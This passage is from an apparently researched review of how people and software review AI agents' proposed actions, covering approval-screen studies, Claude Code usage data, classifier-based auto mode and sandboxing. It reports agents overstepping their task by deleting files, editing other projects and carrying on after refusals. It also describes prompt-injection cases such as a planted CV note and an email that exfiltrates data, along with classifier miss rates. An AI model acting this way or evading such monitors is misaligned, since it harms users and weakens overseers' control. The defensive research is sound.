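The new screen may have caused false confidence by putting a green check mark beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met. The researchers prepared these marks from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a check mark. The ledger instead takes its facts from a separate record of the agent's tool calls. In the ledger study, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The different sources of evidence might explain why the two studies' results differ, but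 so might the different tasks and the small number of people.

Participants in the third study could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the screens. They were checking answers after the fact, so the study doesn't measure how people treat an action that is about to happen.

Programmers show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants readily found the faults that caused visible failures but often missed the silent ones, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence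 of it but misinterpreted it.

Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they approved commands without examining them and paid attention again only after something went wrong. By then, it is often too late for an approval gate to help. If the office assistant moves the wrong meeting, for example, the user may not notice until they find the meeting room empty.

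### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that people also tend to trust flawed plans. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

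Three of the six tasks began with a flawed plan. Among participants who saw the plan but couldn't edit it, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and group. In one task, the user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both in a single step and the agent carried out only one. Participants who could edit the plan got the right result in just 10% to 13% of cases. This flaw was partly about the software's own format, which participants had only just learned, so it is a weak test of how well people judge a plan in ordinary language.

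Editing could also damage a good plan. The agent's original plan for the alarm was correct, and 95% of runs ended correctly without human involvement. When participants could edit the plan but not the later actions, this fell to 75%. Letting users only approve or refuse a plan avoids this problem, but then they can't repair a bad one.

Checking individual actions helped most with planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The share of correct results rose from 6% without human involvement to 23% when participants could check each action. Participants could see the mistake only when the agent chose a specific itinerary, which supports showing users the important values as well as the outline of a plan.

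The agent's average success rate across all six tasks was 54% without help and only 56% when people could edit the plan and check the actions. Participants with more control found the work more demanding. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now obsolete, so these success rates no longer describe what agents can do. People's trust in plausible plans may have changed less. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

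### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A user can watch an agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of answering prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with *dark patterns*, which are designs that manipulate users, such as an already ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator. The researchers counted letting the video continue as approval and skipping the task as an objection.

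Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance of dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the dark pattern both when supervising and when working alone, and in the remaining two, participants did worse when supervising. The largest improvement was for harmful default settings, which 80% avoided when supervising and 33% when working alone. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so one person could change it by about nine points.

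The result may be partly due to Operator itself. Tang and colleagues chose it because it resisted dark patterns best of the six agents they had tested, and comparing supervised runs with people working alone doesn't show what the supervisor added. Participants also often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even when they hadn't noticed the manipulation. They lost nothing by stopping a recording, but a user who needed the purchase or booking would have to finish it some other way.

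Supervisors also looked at less of each page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." In 66% of responses about supervised tasks, participants reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this *attentional tunneling*, in which a person follows the agent's actions and misses other things on the page. For example, a user who watches the office assistant fill in Friday at eleven may not look at the other Thursday meeting.

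Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made a choice. Eight described switching between its written plan and its actions, often missing some of the actions. But when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined the request. This is the most encouraging result for approval prompts in these experiments, although the sessions were short and had few prompts, so fatigue had little time to develop.

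### Noticing that someone has hijacked the agent

A prompt injection can make an agent work against its own user while appearing helpful. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice. They gave each of 303 people three of nine tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a CV steered an agent that was helping to choose a job candidate. In another, a malicious email made a mail assistant send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

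The participants saw one of three kinds of warning:

- With a single disclaimer at the start, the noticing rate was 8.6%.
- With a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, it was 20.0%.
- With an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious, it was 25.0%.

The overall rate was 14.1%. Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower figures probably refer to single tasks rather than people. Even the rate with the alert is low, given that the alert told people to be suspicious.

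The comparison between warnings is less reliable than it looks. Li and colleagues describe three nearly equal groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. This unexplained difference raises doubts about whether random assignment produced the groups they compared. The participants also weren't approving or refusing actions, so the 8.6% figure doesn't measure how often people catch bad actions when asked to approve them.

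The alerts helped more when people could easily check what the agent had done. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert for a cover letter, and from 10% to 50% for a web search. It rose only from 8% to 15% for travel booking and from 9% to 15% for email. Each figure for the alert is probably based on about 20 people. The pattern makes sense, since an alert gives users a reason to check, but they still have to do the checking themselves.

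A warning can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and some said the alerts had made the system seem safer. People who had been confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI noticed the attack about as rarely as the others (8.0% compared with 8.9%).

### Older research on warnings and automation

These failures were known before language agents existed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem as one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, its supervisor gets less of the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually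 reliable. A person reviewing an agent that is right 98% of the time therefore has little reason to expect a mistake.

Research on computer security found similar habits with prompts. Hossain and colleagues summarise studies in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens for phone apps, and people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. They also note that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. Explanations can also reduce people's reliance on bad advice if they make the advice easier to check. Design can therefore reduce inattention, but adding text alone won't eliminate it.

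### Why laboratory catch rates may not carry over

Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the harmful proposals in the ledger study, while Anthropic's testers approved 86%. The frequency of harmful proposals probably explains part of the gap. Half of the proposals in the ledger study were harmful, and the volunteers' only job was to review them. Anthropic's testers were busy programming and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, which is closer to how people use agents.

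If harmful proposals are rare, people have less reason to look for them, so the ledger's 24.2% is probably too optimistic for daily use. The ledger's longer decision time also matters more when prompts are frequent. Fifty decisions a day would take about 28 minutes at the ledger's median speed, compared with 14 minutes for the short description. Users who saw the ledger that often might stop reading it, and a session of 12 decisions is too short to show whether they would.

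Other differences may make laboratory reviewers worse than real ones. Participants usually judged actions in an invented situation, with nothing of their own at risk. A real user, for example, knows which Thursday meeting they meant and would be embarrassed to announce the wrong one. None of these experiments followed people for weeks on their own work, so none shows whether real users catch more or fewer bad actions overall than participants did. Records of daily use can show how often people approve actions, but usually not which of those actions were harmful.

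### What an approval screen should show

Hossain and colleagues base their screen on four principles: repeat what the user originally asked for, show the exact action, state its combined effect with earlier steps, and let the reviewer check each claim. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests adding the agent's assumptions, which participants valued and sometimes used to find errors. For the emails about the meeting, the screen could contain the following:

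| Part of the screen | What the user would see |
|---|---|
| The original request | "Move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell the four attendees" |
| The exact action | The full message and all four email addresses |
| The consequence | Four people will learn that the budget meeting is now on Friday at eleven |
| The evidence | Links to Thursday's calendar entry and its list of attendees |
| Assumptions and gaps | There are two meetings on Thursday, and the assistant chose the budget meeting; it hasn't checked the attendees' calendars |

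There is reasonably good evidence for showing people the request, the exact action and the history, because unsafe approvals fell as Hossain and colleagues added them, though they didn't test each part separately. It's still uncertain whether stating the consequence helps. Listing assumptions is a sensible precaution, but it hasn't yet improved accuracy in a controlled comparison.

The source of each line matters as much as its content. The harness should fill in the addresses, times and attendees from the pending tool calls and its own records, since a summary by the model can repeat the model's mistake. The model's assumptions are harder to fill in, because the harness may have no record that the model chose between two meetings. The harness can at least check the calendar and show that there were two. It also shouldn't mark a requirement as complete based only on the agent's report.

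The user also needs more options than accept and reject. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative to the agent's proposal, and one of Tang and colleagues' participants wanted to see the top three choices before deciding. Here, the screen could offer the other Thursday meeting as an option. A user who meant that meeting could then correct the mistake before the assistant sent anything, without having to spot it from a list of addresses.

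## How do people handle approval prompts in daily use?

Programmers who use coding agents at work answer approval prompts for months, on projects they care about. Companies that make these agents can count the answers, and researchers can collect session logs or ask users what they do, but this evidence rarely shows which commands were harmful.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Anthropic did not say how many prompts these rates were based on or what period they covered.

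Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That makes the rate much weaker evidence of reflexive approval. Suppose a user answers 1,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful commands, and refuses 30. The user may have refused all ten harmful commands and 20 harmless ones, or approved all ten and refused 30 harmless ones. The approval rate is 97% either way, but the unsafe approval rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

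Unless harmful commands outnumber refusals, the approval rate doesn't prove that users approved any harmful commands. Anthropic doesn't say what share of real prompts is harmful. If the share is below 3%, which seems likely for ordinary programming, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is careful or careless.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, which could be due to approval fatigue or to better models that propose fewer bad commands. The mix of prompts may have changed too, because users who switch prompts off drop out of the count, and users who allow routine commands in advance see only the less routine ones. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, is still better evidence of inattention.

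Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, since flagged sessions are the suspicious ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether users saw a prompt for the harmful action itself or had allowed it through an earlier rule.

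### Plans and single steps

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. If everyone approved prompts automatically, this gap wouldn't exist, so many users evidently read plans and judge them.

One reason may be that users see planning as their job and running commands as the agent's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and attributed the decisions in it to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which command to run. When users are prompted to approve a command, they are therefore making a kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent.

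A plan combines many choices, so the gap doesn't show that people examine each one more closely. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of objecting to something in a 16-step plan. The size of plans could therefore explain the whole gap, though real objections aren't independent and many plans are shorter.

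People may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. The office assistant's user might reject a plan because they prefer Friday afternoon, then miss a wrong address in the emails that follow. In the experiment by He and colleagues, few participants distrusted flawed plans, so the 39% is weak evidence of how many dangerous plans people catch.

### Switching the prompts off

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

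Some of these rules allow far more than they appear to. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any program it can write in Python, including one that deletes files. Anthropic reports that 43% of users have rules of this kind and another 5% allow any shell command, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules.

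62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 25% is a share of sessions, not users, so frequent users count for more. It also doesn't measure risk, which depends on what the agent can access. Skipping prompts may be reasonable in a sandbox with no valuable files, but it removes an important safeguard on a computer with access to customer records.

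### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often users in interactive Claude Code sessions approve everything automatically and how often they interrupt the agent. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the sessions, so they had Claude classify the content. They measured interruptions per *turn*, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted.

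Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the same figures allow less reassuring explanations. Users without prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals they would have made at a prompt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

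Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. Among 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic analyzed, the most common reasons were that users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. An interruption rate of 9% therefore doesn't mean that users stopped something harmful in 9% of turns.

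Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison from outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. But agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's findings. The two datasets cover different people and may use different definitions. In Anthropic's list, only 13%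 of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

Users in these logs objected much more often after seeing results. In 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 3% refusal rate for permission prompts, because one turn can contain many tool calls and most of the complaints probably concerned quality. But it does suggest that programmers rely heavily on checking the agent's work afterwards.

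People may check an agent's work less when they delegate more to it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code that users kept, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues can't say whether the code was better or users were less critical. However, the mostly agent-written code introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line, so less scrutiny is the more likely explanation, unless the tasks were very different.

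### What programmers say about their approvals

Usage counts don't record why people click "approve". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people directly in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then using the answers to design a survey. They recruited through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other networks, and 115 people gave usable responses. The questions about permissions went to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

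Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| Reported behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Takes more care with requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges | 76.6% |
| Takes more care with unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The interviews show how this decline happens. One person worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that if they had three hours to deliver some work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A third often approved requests without much thought because they were in a rush. A fourth complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

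People may click "approve" out of habit or to meet a deadline, as well as out of trust, so Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. For example, the office assistant's user might approve 30 emails to Dev during a busy month. A program that learned from those clicks could stop asking about emails to Dev, although the user had approved them only to get through the day.

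Respondents report taking extra care with deletions, which suggests that some users approve routine commands with little review but still catch serious mistakes. This works only if they can tell which requests are serious.

These are self-reports that nobody checked against logs. Respondents may overestimate how carefully they read, and Salerno and colleagues think more people have probably become less careful than admit it. The participants were volunteers, who may hold stronger views about permissions than most users. The survey had no question about which tools people used, so it can't show whether behavior differs between products.

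### Exceeding the task within the permissions

Even a careful answer to an approval prompt may not determine what the agent does next. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another interviewee gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. The agents may not have broken any rules, because their permissions covered more than the task.

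A third interviewee refused several requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user may want the agent to find another approach, for instance one that completes the task without a password file it wasn't allowed to read. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach.

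Anthropic describes similar behaviour inside the company. In one example adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. (This is a different team from the one that studied manipulative websites.) The agent had gone beyond the scope of the task in 10.2% of these episodes and violated an explicit instruction in 38.3%. An episode could count toward both figures.

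These are shares of complaints, not of sessions or actions. They also leave out every case where the developer didn't notice the problem or fixed it without telling the agent. About 28% of the sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Most of the episodes wasted effort or damaged trust, and 90.5% caused no irreversible damage to a system. The 90.5% figure is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample. If it is roughly right, it helps explain why people become relaxed about approvals.

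### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. ("YOLO mode" is a common name for running an agent without approval prompts.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them come from GitHub, where users report software problems. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security vulnerabilities.

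Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it had done damage. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label them all, and then reviewed its work.

Zhong and colleagues identify user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run with automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. At least six reports involved both problems. Weak protection in the harness contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168. These causes also overlap, because harmful actions usually needed more than one failure.

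Reading carefully isn't always enough, because some prompts are uninformative. One request, to run `python3 setup.py`, looked routine but didn't show what the script would do. In another, Codex asked to run a long chain of commands that would replace a word in a file, and one of the options would also have allowed the same editing command in future without asking. The prompt showed the commands, but the user had to work out which file would change.

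A temporary exception can become dangerous. In one report, a Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user's decision was reasonable for the duplicates, but the setting also applied to the rest of the project.

The collection shows how approval can fail, but not how often. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a bad command they refused, which usually goes unreported. Popular products also attract more reports. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and Codex for 61, but these counts can't show which is more dangerous because nobody knows how many sessions each product had.

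The reports can't show how much risk automatic approval adds. It was a cause in about 28% of them, and 25% of Claude Code sessions began with prompts bypassed. The similar percentages aren't good evidence that skipping prompts makes almost no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, many describe weaknesses instead of accidents, and their writers may not have mentioned whether prompts were on. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful actions in similar sessions with and without prompts.

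### Email and purchases

Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes several existing personal assistants that ask before they send messages or buy things, but no comparable approval rates seem to be public. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where people who reviewed a simulated agent's actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 that went too far (40.3%).

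Anthropic has broader data from a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that companies built on its models. About half of the calls were for software engineering. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls. That figure is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Being involved also doesn't mean that the person approved the action. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for human involvement in the irreversible calls.

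Some agents in the sample were sending meeting reminders automatically. Claude rated this group of calls 7.6 out of 10 for independence from human direction and 1.7 for risk. The sample can't show whether the reminders went to the right people, or whether someone reviewed them where Anthropic couldn't see it.

People may be more cautious about email than about code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. People who do use an email assistant are therefore probably more trusting than the average programmer, so their approval rates might not apply to everyone else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who lets the agent write code without prompts but returns to manual review when its work affects other teams. The quote comes from one satisfied customer in promotional material, but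 it is sensible to review work more closely when it affects other people.

Programmers can also approve quickly and find many mistakes later by running tests or comparing versions of a file. The office assistant's user can't run a test to check whether a message went to the wrong Ana, and may find out only when that Ana replies.

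## Can software take over some approvals?

Checking that an email is going to the right Ana is tedious for someone who has already approved thirty emails that day, but a program can do it the same way every time. Designers have therefore tried to replace some approval prompts with software. Some use a second language model to judge proposed actions and others limit what the agent can reach, and these two methods catch different mistakes.

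### A second model as reviewer

In a 2023 proposal for language agents, fresh instances of a language model review the agent's plan. They receive the plan but not the conversation that produced it. The program asks one instance how the plan could fail and another what its worst side effect might be. Further instances estimate how likely each problem is, and ordinary code averages the estimates. If a problem is too likely and too severe, the agent has to revise the plan or ask a person.

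Averaging the estimates can hide a risk that only one instance notices. Suppose ten instances estimate the chance that the assistant has picked the wrong Thursday meeting. Nine give 1%, and one gives 40% because the calendar contains two meetings that day. The average is 4.9%, so with a threshold of 5% the assistant goes ahead. The designer could use the highest estimate instead, but then a single bad estimate could hold up every email.

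The researcher who made this proposal didn't think it was reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised, so the proposal kept human review as well. Language models have blind spots, and a new instance of the same model probably has the same ones. The wording of the plan can also influence the reviewer. Developers have a reason to weaken the review, since it uses computing time and sometimes blocks useful work. Even a perfect check against the stated goal wouldn't help if the agent and reviewer both understood that goal differently from the person who set it. The proposal didn't include an experiment, and the most detailed public evidence on model reviewers comes from products released three years later.

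### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path between approving every command and turning the prompts off. Auto mode hands most approvals to the classifier that later blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs still started in Manual mode, as did sessions at organisations using the configuration for American health-privacy law.

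Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, although auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Claude Code then allows most read-only actions and edits to the project's files, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The classifier judges most of the remaining actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services.

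According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the classifier receives only part of the session: the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the results of those calls, so text on a malicious web page can't influence it directly. A separate scanner checks the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

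Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, because a persuasive argument for a bad action could affect the verdict. In its tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

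Leaving out the results has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

In the March design, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both stages:

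| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some actions that the first stage rightly stopped. The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some changes isn't permission to overwrite their history.

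Most blocks can be mistakes even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable if they only make the agent try another approach, but they would be annoying if each one interrupted the user.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and given it more information, so the March figures may no longer apply. In tests reported in August, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were deliberately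 malicious, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

In the flagged sessions Anthropic examined, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). But users generally chose their own mode, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission prompts bypassed, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode added.

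The figures for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned this test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

### When auto mode returns to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and approve one for a retry. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. In an unattended run, blocked actions stay blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

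The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". It rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it, as Summer Yue believes happened with OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. That suits a long programming task with tests at the end, but it could be a poor default for an office assistant that finds two Thursday meetings and doesn't know which one the user meant. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on three plans. The test results it published with the August announcement cover only Claude Code.

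Results from programming may not carry over to the earlier email example, because a command that deletes a database often looks dangerous, whereas an email about the wrong meeting looks like any other email. A classifier that stopped 83% of wrong emails and 0.4% of good ones would gain about 3.2 minutes per email compared with sending none, ignoring its running costs. Human reviewers with the ledger gained 1.2 minutes. But the classifier would have to stop just over half of the wrong emails for sending any to be worthwhile.

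### A monitor that tracks where data came from

Some mistakes show up only in a file's history, as when the agent in the invoice example asked to send report.csv to the auditor. In an earlier experiment, reviewers tried the approval screen of the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The ledger gets its facts from a monitor that can also block actions by itself.

The monitor records each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's description. When the agent creates a file from other files, the monitor links the new file to all its sources and to the files they came from, even if the agent used only part of them. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's written restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so it doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign that the action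 is safe.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 proposed actions that broke the user's restrictions and 120 that didn't. It caught 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of the permitted actions and returned "unknown" for two. It caught 95.0% of violations visible in the request itself and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps.

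They then removed parts of the monitor to see how much each helped it catch violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the links between files, the monitor caught 60.0% of these violations, and without accumulated history, it caught only 20.0%. Without the user's restrictions, it caught 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms. General warnings about sensitive actions were therefore a poor substitute for the user's specific restrictions.

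In a separate test, two small language models attempted tasks with the monitor's gate on and off. Each model had 120 runs containing an attack and 120 without one:

| Model and gate | Attack runs with a forbidden effect | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gate off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
| Llama, gate on | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen, gate off | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 110 of 120 |
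| Qwen, gate on | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 106 of 120 |

The gate stopped nearly 90% of the harmful effects but also prevented four legitimate tasks per model. The median check took 24 milliseconds, and the gate made no language-model calls.

These results are promising, but the runs came from only 24 pairs of scenarios, each repeated with small changes, so they are weaker evidence than 120 separate tasks would be. The models were also much smaller than those in current products. Most importantly, the monitor had a complete record of what each tool did. When Hossain and colleagues hid part of that record, the monitor caught only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Because the gate also blocks "unknown" results, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

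They suggest sending the unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In the first test, that person would have made eight decisions instead of 240, and six of the eight proposals were violations. A person who sees few prompts, most of them for real problems, has a much better reason to read each one. But that person would never have seen the seven missed violations.

The monitor can only enforce restrictions that somebody has written down. An office assistant's user might write "don't send salary data outside the company", but is unlikely to write "don't confuse the budget meeting with the planning meeting".

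### Limits that need no judgement

A designer can avoid some approvals by making the harmful action impossible. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* explains that permission settings determine whether a tool call runs, while isolation limits what a running call can reach. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace, but has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

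Isolation is particularly useful for people who can't judge a technical request. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The user chooses which folder the agent can access, and can let it read and change files there but not delete them. Passwords stored on the user's computer stay outside the virtual machine.

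A sandbox can also protect users who have been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the agent sent out secret data in 24 of 25 runs. An approval prompt might not have helped, because the employee thought the task was legitimate. Keeping the secrets out of the agent's reach or blocking the transfer would have stopped the leak regardless of what the employee believed.

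Isolation can fail too. Anthropic found that established sandboxing software held up well and that the weakest parts were those Anthropic had built itself. In one case, data left through a service the agent was allowed to use. Designers therefore need to consider everything an agent could do through each connection they permit.

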